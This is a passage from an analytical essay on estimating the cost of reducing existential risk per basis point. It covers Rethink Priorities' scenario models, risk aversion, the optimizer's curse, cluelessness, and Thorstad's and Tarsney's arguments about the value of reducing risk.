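| *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* | Halving taken from Matheny | not estimated | $1.4–14 trillion |
| Lewis | 1% taken from Millett and Snyder-Beattie | $100 billion | depends on the price of a life-year |

Posner's figure is for an attack that kills 100 million Americans, whereas Shulman and Thornley's are for catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The value of a one-basis-point reduction also depends on whose lives are counted. Shulman and Thornley point out that a measure costing $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone under their cautious assumptions, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

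None of these models contains a measurement of how much spending lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley come closest, because they attribute the reduction they assume to specific measures that somebody could test. They also argue for the biological measures without relying on extinction risk. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1%. Lowering that chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the biological measures would cost.

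Here the frequency and the loss come from past events, and only the measures' effect is assumed. The measures would have to prevent about a fifth of such pandemics to break even, which Shulman and Thornley think is easily achievable. Researchers could gather evidence on this by checking whether wastewater monitoring and better protective equipment contain ordinary outbreaks. Success there would still be weak evidence about a pathogen designed to evade those defences.

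## Harmful side effects, wide ranges and over-optimism

Most of the estimates so far assume that the money either lowers the risk or does nothing, but it could also raise the risk. *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* raises this worry about AI alignment and governance work. NunoSempere suggests, for example, that the safety community may have attracted people who wanted to build powerful AI for profit by talking about how powerful it could become. He points out that the rationality community, a movement around better reasoning that took up AI risk early, played a part in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

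He suggests three responses for funders. They can favour work that seems harmless, such as interpretability (studying what happens inside AI models), though this would still draw attention to AI. They can accept some chance of doing harm. Or they can argue that AI already gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference.

The danger of harmful side effects varies a lot between projects. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, gives speculative examples from pandemic work. Respirators and air filters could hardly make an extinction-level pandemic more likely. Technology for making new vaccines quickly might also make it easier to engineer viruses. Hunting for dangerous viruses, or creating them to prepare for them, could put them in the wrong hands.

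### Twelve scenarios

Laura Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities (2023) includes both failure and harm in the calculation. She imagines twelve ways that a $100 million project could turn out and scales the results to $1 billion. Her inputs combine as follows:

*expected reduction = chance of any effect × (chance it is good − chance it is bad × relative size of the harm) × reduction if good*

The two chances in brackets assume that the project has some effect, so they add up to 100%.

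In scenario 1, the project has a 20% chance of any effect and a 55% chance that the effect is good. A success removes 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion, and a backfire adds 0.1 to 1 times as much. In scenario 4, both chances are 90% and the relative harm is 0.1 to 0.6, but a success is worth the same. Treating each range as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, gives an average of 2.02 basis points for a success and reproduces Duffy's results:

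*scenario 1: 0.20 × (0.55 − 0.45 × 0.40) × 2.02 = 0.15 basis points*

*scenario 4: 0.90 × (0.90 − 0.10 × 0.28) × 2.02 = 1.6 basis points*

Scenarios 1 and 4 both cost about $500 million per basis point if we count only what happens when the project succeeds. Including the chances of failure and harm raises the cost to about $630 million per basis point in scenario 4 and about $6.7 billion in scenario 1.

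The size of the harm matters most when the chances of good and bad effects are nearly even. If a backfire in scenario 1 did as much harm as a success did good, the cost would rise to about $25 billion per basis point. If a backfire did more than 1.22 times as much harm as a success did good, the project would raise the risk on average. Duffy acknowledges that assuming the harm is smaller than the benefit favours existential risk work, and that even her 20% chance of having an effect is fairly high.

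| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance the effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Cost per basis point | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.15 | $6.7 billion | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | $3.3 billion | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | $1.3 billion | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | $630 million | 188 |
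| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | $670 million | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | $310 million | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | $140 million | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | $290 million | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | $145 million | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | $14 million | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | $1.8 million | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | $18 million | 6,320 |

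The last column counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. On the same measure, giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, gains 19 healthy years per $1,000. That is slightly better than scenario 1 and about a tenth as good as scenario 4. Giving to reduce existential risk would match the bed nets at a cost of roughly $6 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

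Duffy calls scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because they go beyond what even optimistic researchers in the field usually claim. According to Clatterbuck, those researchers typically say that an effective project removes 0.1 to 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or $100 million to $10 billion per basis point. Yet under the logarithmic microdoom model, which has no term for harm, AI safety work costs about $1 million per basis point, cheaper than even scenario 11.

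### Donors who dislike risk

By expected value, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth the same as saving 10 for certain. Many people disagree. In Duffy's informal Twitter poll, about a third of the risk-averse respondents would take the gamble only if the chance was above 5%.

She models several kinds of risk aversion. A donor may want above all to avoid wasting money or making things worse, which she calls difference-making risk aversion. The table shows the effect of a low level of this aversion in two formal models, risk-weighted expected utility and weighted linear utility. The figures are risk-adjusted healthy years per $1,000, and a negative number means the donor would rather do nothing.

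| | No risk aversion | Risk-weighted expected utility | Weighted linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 |
| Scenario 1 | 13 | −8 | −8 |
| Scenario 4 | 188 | 2 | 32 |
| Scenario 7 | 844 | −16 | 100 |
| Scenario 9 | 806 | −500 | −500 |

Scenario 9 falls from about 42 times as good as nets to much worse than doing nothing, because it has an 80% chance of achieving nothing and a 9% chance of doing harm. Scenario 4 falls from ten times as good as nets to twice as good in one model and a tenth as good in the other.

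The exact numbers deserve little weight. Scenario 7 differs from scenario 4 only in that success removes more risk, so it is odd that scenario 7 is negative when scenario 4 is positive. Chance variation in the simulation may explain this.

A gentler version gives a project credit for changing the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. Projects that are likely to work and unlikely to backfire then keep most of their value. Scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12 still lose value, and their value becomes negative when the donor dislikes uncertainty more strongly.

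Other donors mainly want to avoid terrible outcomes for the world, which should favour preventing extinction. Duffy writes that it does, relative to other causes, but in her summary table, moderate aversion of this kind shrinks scenario 4's lead over nets from tenfold to almost nothing. Clatterbuck adds that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since humanity could survive for a long time under a miserable AI dictatorship.

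Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to harm. *Better difference-making views* argues that this may lead a donor to favour inaction across the board, because nearly every intervention has some chance of backfiring, including in ways nobody has thought of. That seems a good reason to use these models to compare projects, and to be more careful about using them to decide whether to act at all.

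### The cross-cause model

In late 2023, Rethink Priorities released a public tool for comparing existential risk projects with projects in global health and animal welfare. Users enter their own ranges for the chance that a project works, the chance that it backfires, and the size of the future. By default, the tool's "AI Misalignment Megaproject" costs at least $8 billion and has a 2.7% chance of having any effect. Any effect has a 70% chance of being good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one.

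In a comment on the release, NunoSempere worked out that these defaults imply a reduction of about 0.6% in existential risk over the next century for $8 billion to $20 billion. In his 2026 review of funding thresholds, he converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. That is a mistake. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost is

*$8 billion ÷ 60 = $133 million to $20 billion ÷ 60 = $333 million*

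per basis point, about 83 times higher than the figures he gives.

Even the corrected cost range may be too low. Another commenter pointed out that the 0.6% ignores the chance of backfire. If that figure treats every effect as a success, including harm multiplies the benefit by 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.61, and the range becomes about $220 million to $550 million. The tool also measures effects as proportional cuts in yearly risk. If the 0.6% is a relative reduction in a 10% risk, all of these costs are ten times higher.

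NunoSempere thought a 3% chance of success was too pessimistic for a project with $8 billion to spend. Derek Shiller, who helped build the model, replied that the technical problems might be impossible to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough to solve without the $8 billion, and that people might not adopt even a good solution. He thought it plausible that the project had a higher chance of having an effect, but a lower chance that the effect would be good.

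The defaults were not measured. Shiller advised users to put "very little trust" in them because his team had failed to agree on the values and decided not to endorse any. A different commenter warned that people would use them as defaults anyway.

### Why the averages jump about

The same tool draws 150,000 random samples. When users allow for a long future, the average value of an existential risk project switches between positive and negative from one run to the next. Shiller's team found that the average takes billions of samples to stabilize.

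A simplified case shows why. Suppose a project prevents extinction in 1 of every 100,000 simulated worlds and causes it in 1 of every 200,000. It does twice as much good as harm, but a run of 150,000 worlds will contain on average only 1.5 extinctions prevented and 0.75 caused. In about 19% of runs, the project will cause more extinctions than it prevents, so it will look harmful. Another 26% will show no net effect. With 15 million worlds, the expected counts are 150 and 75, and the estimated effect almost never has the wrong sign.

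Duffy's results show signs of the same problem. Scenario 2 is the same as scenario 1 except that the risk reduction is twice as large, so it should be worth at most twice as much. But the published values are 13 healthy years for scenario 1 and 47 for scenario 2, which is 3.6 times as much.

More samples fix this kind of noise, but they can't help if the average depends on guesses about extremes. NunoSempere's model of AI safety work has a median cost of $26.7 million per basis point but a mean of $93.8 billion. The standard deviation is about $70 trillion, 750 times the mean. A ratio that large would occur if about two in a million draws accounted for nearly all of the average.

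The cause is division by a number that may be close to zero. Suppose a $10 million project has an equal chance of removing 1 basis point or a thousandth of one. The cost per basis point is either $10 million or $10 billion, and the mean of those is about $5 billion. But a funder who backed 100 such projects would spend $1 billion and remove about 50 basis points, at $20 million each. The funder should therefore average the reductions first and divide afterwards:

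*cost per basis point = expected cost ÷ expected reduction*

NunoSempere also reports the inverse ratio, risk reduction per dollar. Its mean is 0.1358 basis points per $1 million, or about $7.4 million per basis point. The same model therefore supports a headline figure of $7.4 million, $26.7 million or $93.8 billion per basis point. For a funder who wants the most risk reduction from a fixed budget, the $7.4 million figure is the most relevant and the $93.8 billion figure is useless.

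The $7.4 million figure should still be treated with caution, because it depends heavily on the most favourable draws. The median draw removes only 0.0374 basis points per $1 million, less than a third of the mean. Anyone who doubts that the field could have lowered existential risk by as much as 2%, the top of NunoSempere's range, should expect a higher cost. A median is less sensitive to extreme draws, but it ignores how large the rare successes are, so it would assign no value to a project with a 49% chance of saving the world.

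One compromise is to give extreme results less weight. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund in May that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Its *Methodology* describes a sceptical setting that counts most simulated results in full but gives less and less weight to those above the 97.5th percentile. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that this cut-off is a judgement call and that a different one would change the results.

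The 2023 tool also draws each input independently, which ignores any correlations between them. Shiller gives the example of projects being more likely to backfire when humanity is also going to spread quickly through space. The harm would then fall mostly on the largest futures, and the expected value could become hugely negative even though every input looked reasonable.

### The best-looking estimate is probably too high

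Funders usually compare many projects and choose the one that looks best. That project usually looks best partly because it is good and partly because the errors in its estimate happened to favor it. Its estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if each project was assessed without bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose ten projects all really cost $100 million per basis point. The evaluators don't know this, and their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, equally often in either direction. Even if no evaluator is biased or careless, the best-looking project will usually seem about 30 times better than it is, at around $3 million per basis point. With 100 projects, the best-looking one will seem nearly 300 times better than it is.

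The curse is weaker when projects truly differ a lot, because the top-ranked project is then more likely to be the best one, and stronger when the estimates are noisy, as nearly all of them are here. People also tend to write up projects they already find promising, which adds another round of selection. Selection alone could produce a gap as large as the hundredfold difference between ALLFED's and Buhl's estimates for resilient foods.

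### Karnofsky's correction

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a remedy in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). An evaluator should start with a prior, meaning a belief about how good projects of this kind usually are, and adjust it only as far as the reliability of the new estimate justifies. A rough calculation that implies an astonishing result should change that belief very little.

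With costs written as powers of ten, so that $1 billion is 9 and $10 million is 7, and with bell-shaped uncertainty around both numbers, the rule is

*adjusted cost = (prior ÷ p² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ p² + 1 ÷ e²)*

Here *p* is the spread of the prior and *e* is the typical error of the estimate, both measured in powers of ten. The following example uses a prior of $1 billion per basis point, with a spread of about a factor of three (*p* = 0.5), and two hypothetical projects.

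| | Raw estimate | Typical error | Adjusted cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpile | $10 million | factor of 3 | $100 million |
| Speculative AI project | $100,000 | factor of 100 | $580 million |

The AI project looked 100 times better than the respirators before the correction, but looks nearly six times worse after it. For the respirators, the calculation is (9 × 4 + 7 × 4) ÷ 8 = 8, which means 10^8 dollars, or $100 million.

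The size of the correction depends on how uncertain an estimate is, not on how small the probability is. The chance of a large asteroid impact this century is about 1 in a million, but astronomers know it to within about a factor of two, so a prior would hardly change it. A 1 in a million estimate of an AI project's chance of success could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Choosing the prior is the hard part, because evaluators of existential risk projects have no measured results to base it on. Even GiveWell, which can draw on trials of bed nets and medicines, warns that its cost-effectiveness figures "should not be taken literally". The published estimates for existential risk projects are a poor substitute for measured results, because they vary enormously and the prior is supposed to correct them.

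The spread of the prior can also determine which project looks better. If it were a factor of 1,000 instead of three, the respirators would cost about $11 million per basis point and the AI project $1.7 million, so the AI project would again be more cost-effective. A sceptic needs some reason to think that extremely cheap reductions are rare. The most convincing reason is probably that the effects of many promising social programmes shrink or disappear when researchers test them properly. That supports a strong correction for a project that resembles those programmes, but it is weaker evidence for one in a field where a single discovery might matter a great deal.

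### When nobody knows the sign

Some philosophers doubt that more careful work would eventually show whether a project helps, as the corrections so far assume. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance about consequences. Helping someone across a road slightly changes when people meet and which children they have, with vast consequences later, but we have no particular reason to expect those consequences to be good rather than bad, so it seems fair to treat them as cancelling out. She thinks the difficult cases are those where there are serious reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them.

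AI safety research may have harmful side effects. Suppose a $100 million programme lowers existential risk by 10 basis points through better safety methods, but also helps companies build powerful AI sooner, which raises the risk by 2 to 20 basis points. The evidence doesn't favour either the ordinary or the geometric midpoint of that range. Using the ordinary midpoint, 11, the programme raises risk by 1 basis point overall. Using the geometric midpoint, 6.3, it lowers risk by 3.7 basis points, at $27 million per basis point.

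Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument further in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025). People are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions, or can describe them only very coarsely, so they can't give each one a probability. He argues that this makes any single best guess about the total effect arbitrary. An honest estimate would be a range of expected values. If that range includes both positive and negative values, someone who cares equally about everyone affected should suspend judgement on whether the project is better than doing nothing.

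If a project raises existential risk or leaves it unchanged, it has no cost per basis point of risk reduction. Even if it lowers the risk, that might not make the long-run future better if that future contains enormous suffering. This second doubt doesn't change the cost per basis point, but it makes it unclear why anyone should pay it.

A common reply is that people have to act anyway, and a rough best guess is better than none. On this view, if the unknown effects seem as likely to be good as bad, people can decide based on the known ones. DiGiovanni argues that treating the unknown effects as zero is itself a precise guess without support. Defenders of best guesses can point to forecasters' successes on unclear political questions, though these are mostly short-term.

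Another option is to choose projects with fewer ways to go wrong. Clatterbuck argues that effects are easier to predict when a project changes one part of a system that people understand, such as giving a hospital protective equipment, than when it upends a whole system or depends on how governments react. Choosing such projects does little for the second sign, but it helps with the first, because it is much easier to believe that respirators lower the risk from pandemics than that a particular AI treaty lowers the risk from AI.

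Cluelessness is also a problem for global health work. Saving a child from malaria changes population, economic growth and how much meat people eat. One reader of Duffy's report estimated that the suffering of farmed animals reduces the value of GiveWell's top charities by about 9%, and thought that growing meat consumption could make this worse. Effects on wild animals might be even larger, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad. A donor who rejects existential risk projects because their consequences are unknowable would need some reason to ignore the same problem when buying bed nets.

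Rethink Priorities' model now lets users leave out effects they consider unknowable. It divides the future into six periods, from the first five years to everything after 500 years, and gives each a cluelessness factor between 0 and 1. A user who thinks guesses about effects after 100 years are arbitrary can set the last two factors to 0 and judge a project by its earlier effects. Existential risk projects can still do well, as in Duffy's scenario 4, because a catastrophe this century would kill billions of people who are alive now or will be born soon. DiGiovanni's objection also applies here, since the omitted effects may be larger than the ones counted.

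## How long the reduction lasts and how other dangers shrink it

Lowering the risk from one danger by a basis point can raise humanity's chance of survival by less than a basis point, because something else may kill everyone in the same century or a later one. How much less depends on how long humanity has to survive for the intervention to count as a success.

### Other dangers and later centuries

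Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, and other, unrelated dangers have a 20% chance. Humanity survives the century with probability

*(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.20) = 79.2%*

Lowering the pandemic risk by one basis point, to 0.99%, raises the chance of survival from 79.2% to 79.208%, a gain of only 0.8 basis points. The other 0.2 basis points are the chance that the project prevents the pandemic but something else kills everyone.

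The gain is even smaller if the dangers tend to occur together. If a world war could cause both a pandemic and a nuclear winter, the other dangers might kill everyone in 60% of the cases where the pandemic would have, leaving a gain of 0.4 basis points. But if the 1% already excludes cases where something else would have killed everyone, the gain is the full basis point.

Later centuries reduce the gain in the same way. Leaving aside other dangers in this century, the gain in the chance of surviving ten centuries is

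*gain this century × (1 − risk in each later century)^9*

If the risk is 10% in each of the nine later centuries, cutting this century's risk by one basis point raises the chance of surviving all ten centuries by 0.39 basis points. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, the gain is 0.99 basis points. A project that spends $100 million for each basis point it cuts from this century's risk therefore spends about $258 million per basis point of ten-century survival in the first case and $101 million in the second.

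| Danger after this century | Period to survive | Basis points gained from removing one now |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | This century | 1 |
| 10% in each century | Ten centuries | 0.39 |
| 0.1% in each century | Ten centuries | 0.99 |
| 10% in each of two centuries, then none | All time | 0.81 |
| 10% in every century | All time | 0 |

The project has value despite the zero in the last row. If the risk never falls, humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does now, but the project increases the expected time before that happens.

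Shorter periods cause similar confusion. A project that removes one basis point of risk this decade and then ends removes at most one basis point this century, while one that does the same every decade removes nearly ten. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, also uses "one basis point" for a relative reduction of 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 20%, that is only a fifth of a basis point in the usual, absolute sense.

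### Thorstad's correction of the pandemic estimate

Thorstad argues that published calculations often ignore both problems. One of his examples is Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplies the reduction, 10^−8, by 10^16 future lives, but living all those lives would take a billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, it has to be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many estimates for this century, so a reduction that looks small would require a very large cut in the risk per century.

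His main example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion health programme. They assumed that preventing extinction would save a million years of human life, or 10,000 centuries with 10 billion people alive at a time. Thorstad instead assumes a constant total risk *r* in every century, of which biological risk is only a part. If the programme lowers this century's risk by *d*, it saves

*10^12 × d ÷ r life-years*

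The 10^12 is the number of life-years in one century, and 1 ÷ *r* is the expected number of centuries saved by preventing extinction now. With a total risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries instead of 10,000, so each life-year costs 2,000 times as much. With a total risk of 1%, it is 100 centuries, and each life-year costs 100 times as much.

| Source of the biological risk | Published cost per life-year | If total risk is 20% per century | If total risk is 1% per century |
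|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: engineered pandemics | $0.125 | $250 | $25 |
| Survey: natural pandemics | $5 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Pathogen research: high estimate | $31 | $62,000 | $3,100 |
| Pathogen research: low estimate | $1,600 | $3.1 million | $156,000 |
| Power law: terrorism | $18 | $36,000 | $1,800 |
| Power law: war | $50 | $100,000 | $5,000 |

These figures correct two errors in Thorstad's table. He enters the risk from natural pandemics as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, which makes his revised costs for them ten times too low. He also gives $13 where the table above has $25. His figure implies a biological risk of 2%, which is more than the total risk of 1%. The $25 figure is based on a biological risk capped at 1%.

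For comparison, he puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per life-year. None of the estimates is lower than that if the total risk is 20%, and only the one for engineered pandemics is lower if the total risk is 1%.

Thorstad also calculates a more favourable version, in which the programme cuts biological risk by 1% in every future century, and attributes this assumption to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. The one-century version seems fairer because the $250 billion pays for only a century of disease control.

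These corrections change the value of reducing risk by a basis point but don't change the cost of doing so. Thorstad's separate objection about population has the same effect. If birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, one projection he cites implies that only 20 billion to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills everyone.

### Why a high risk can make a reduction less valuable

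Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) extends the argument with a model by Ord in which every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. The size of the risk cancels out, as it did in the economic model that halved all non-natural risk for a century. Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth exactly one extra century, whether that risk was 20% or 2%.

An absolute reduction in existential risk is worth less when the risk is higher. If the risk per century is *r*, a reduction of one basis point is worth 0.0001 ÷ *r* centuries of human existence. That is about 18 days if the risk is 20% per century, and ten years if it is 0.1%. People who warn that humanity is in great danger may therefore be weakening their own case for the long-term value of reducing that danger.

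Reducing this century's risk is worth more if future centuries are more valuable, but this matters mostly when the risk is low. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, and nearly 50,000 times if it is 0.2%.

The objection has little force against cost-benefit cases that count only people alive today, because most of their benefits arrive within a few decades.

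### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a dangerous period in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. Supporters of this view, which they call the time of perils hypothesis, think humanity will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries.

Thorstad calculates what cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth in centuries of human existence if this were true.

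| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reduction is 200 basis points. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, each basis point is worth eight years, compared with 18 days if the risk stays at 20% forever. A long dangerous period would make each basis point worth much less, because surviving this century helps little when 49 equally dangerous ones follow. A second dangerous period far in the future matters less. In Muñoz Morán's simulations of short-lived measures, adding one lowers their value by slightly under a fifth.

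Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall, and finds none of them convincing.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would reduce the risk as much as their argument requires. For example, a united humanity would care about everyone's survival rather than one nation's. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make survival at most about 20 times more important to those countries.

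The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that economic growth will eventually make people safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk may rise at first but then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but real governments have good reason to leave the expense to one another.

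Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars, and so could an engineered virus. Greater distances might protect against these dangers, but settling enough star systems would take many millennia.

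Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI will end the dangerous period. This is a serious gap, because AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. Supporters of the hypothesis suggest that well-controlled AI could enforce weapons treaties and block hostile AI, and that cheap detection and sterilisation could stop pandemics. If they are right, the dangerous period might last only decades. But whoever controlled such an AI might impose a permanent dictatorship.

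The historical record is ambiguous about how long a high risk would last. Humanity has survived natural dangers for a very long time, so any high risk must be recent, but it may not be brief. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined today's most worrying dangers, and new technology may create others. He also notes that if humanity survives the next thousand years, that will be some evidence that the threats weren't extremely severe.

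A donor doesn't have to be confident in the hypothesis for it to matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this one. Preventing extinction now then saves an average of

*0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 104.5 centuries*

One basis point is therefore worth about a year, and 96% of that value comes from the less likely scenario. A fairly sceptical person can still place a high value on reducing risk now, but almost all of that value depends on a scenario they think is probably false.

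### Preventing a catastrophe and delaying it

The calculations so far assume that a project which lowers the risk this century doesn't move it to the next. Muñoz Morán gives the example of a law restricting computing power for AI, which a later government is likely to repeal after five years. How much the law reduces the risk depends on whether the danger passes with time or would still be there after the repeal.

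Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and the law halves this for five years. That removes about 25 basis points of risk in total. Repealing the law afterward returns the yearly risk to 0.1% but doesn't undo the reduction from those five years.

Now suppose the danger comes from a single event. Without the law, companies will build an extremely powerful AI in three years, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone. With it, they wait until the law ends and then build the AI with the same 10% risk. The law therefore reduces the risk over five years by 1,000 basis points but doesn't reduce the risk over the century. If the AI does kill everyone, the law will still have given people a few more years of life.

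A delay can also help prevent disaster. If researchers used the extra time to lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.9%, the law would remove 10 basis points from the century's risk. The estimate should then depend on what researchers could learn in that time, not on how dangerous the AI would have been without the law.

Muñoz Morán doubts that most measures make a difference for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else may do the same thing later. A law deserves less credit if another government would have passed it four years later. But a physical shield against asteroids might last for thousands of years.

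A temporary measure can have large long-term benefits. Muñoz Morán considers a yearly extinction risk of about 0.22% for a century and 0.01% after that, in a world that ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for just the first five years adds 28.6 years to humanity's expected survival. This lowers extinction risk by about 55 basis points in total, so each basis point adds roughly half a year.

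Making a measure last longer brings diminishing returns, because humanity may not survive long enough to benefit from the later years. In Muñoz Morán's constant-risk model, extending a measure from 5 to 50 years makes it more than nine times as valuable, but extending it from 500 to 2,000 years raises its value by only about half.

### Tarsney's bound

Tarsney asks how much humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years if everyone worked on nothing else for all that time. He takes one percentage point as a very safe minimum, then works out what share of that effort $1 million would buy. This avoids having to estimate the effect of any particular project.

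- Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year provide about 10^13 hours of work a year, or 10^16 in a thousand years.
- $1 million pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours.
- That is 2 × 10^−12 of the total, so its share of the one percentage point is 2 × 10^−14.

At that rate, reducing the risk by one basis point costs $5 quadrillion, about 50 times the world's annual output. Tarsney intends this as an upper limit on the cost. He expects early spending to achieve more than the average, because people can do the most useful work first and because money spent now can prevent catastrophes throughout the thousand years. He thinks the true reduction could easily be several orders of magnitude larger.

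The bound depends on the figure of one percentage point, which is a judgement. It also applies to spending in general rather than to every project. Finding the last 10-kilometre asteroids, for example, costs about seven times as much on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Tarsney accepts that someone could argue for a smaller effect, either because the world is too chaotic to predict what a project will do or because the world's course is already nearly fixed.

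He asks whether such a tiny reduction could do more good than spending the $1 million on global health, which he estimates would gain 10,000 healthy years of life. He counts only benefits more than a thousand years from now. He assumes that these benefits end at the first event that would make the earlier rescue irrelevant, such as a later extinction or the arrival of another intelligent species that would have replaced humanity anyway.

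If people stay on Earth and together enjoy 6 billion healthy years of life each year, the expected benefit is roughly

*2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^9 ÷ yearly chance of such an event*

This exceeds 10,000 healthy years only if the yearly chance is below about 1 in 80 million. If people instead spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit rises to about 1 in 7,400, or 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would spend about a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, which lowers the limit to about 0.15% per century.

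Tarsney's conclusion becomes more favourable to reducing existential risk when he allows for uncertainty. He assumes at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement and, if that happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the yearly probability of an event cancelling the benefit is 1 in a million or less. These two assumptions alone make reducing existential risk at least 47 times as good as the health spending. But most of that value depends on a one-in-a-million combination of circumstances, and the chance that the money makes any difference is also tiny. Tarsney worries that it is fanatical to base decisions on such small probabilities.

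A lower cost per basis point makes the argument much less dependent on such remote possibilities. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, or $1 billion per basis point. At that price, reducing extinction risk is a better use of money than the health spending, even if people never leave the Earth and the yearly chance of a nullifying event is as high as 5%.

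## Why so few estimates are published and what funders use instead

GiveWell publishes estimates of what it costs to save a life by preventing malaria, but donors who want to prevent extinction have nothing similar. Eevee (2023) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* A commenter called Larks, who had done something similar for many years, replied that it had become a huge amount of painful work and that it was never clear how many people it helped.

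### Why evaluators rarely publish a number

The main obstacle is a lack of feedback. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on where to donate, assesses global health charities using randomised trials, evaluations of similar programmes, and checks on how its own predictions turned out. Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* explains that these tools are hard to apply to projects meant to affect the long-term future. The organisation also expects a few big successes to account for most of the good it does, so its past grants are a poor guide to a new grant's chance of success.

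Experts often disagree about whether a grant is positive or negative, and the field has no widely accepted metrics, according to Townsend's *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (2023). Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, runs the fund, and Townsend assessed it for Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to the public.

Evaluators also have little time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 and in recent years mostly supported AI safety, spent about an hour on each one, according to NunoSempere. Founders Pledge usually spends about 20 days researching an organisation it ends up recommending (*Our approach to charity*). That much research would be hard to justify for most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. The fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each (*EA Funds is launching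 the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor). If a day of research costs $500 (an invented figure), 20 days would use up nearly a quarter of the average grant. At $100 million per basis point, such a grant would remove about 0.04 microdooms, far too little for anyone to detect.

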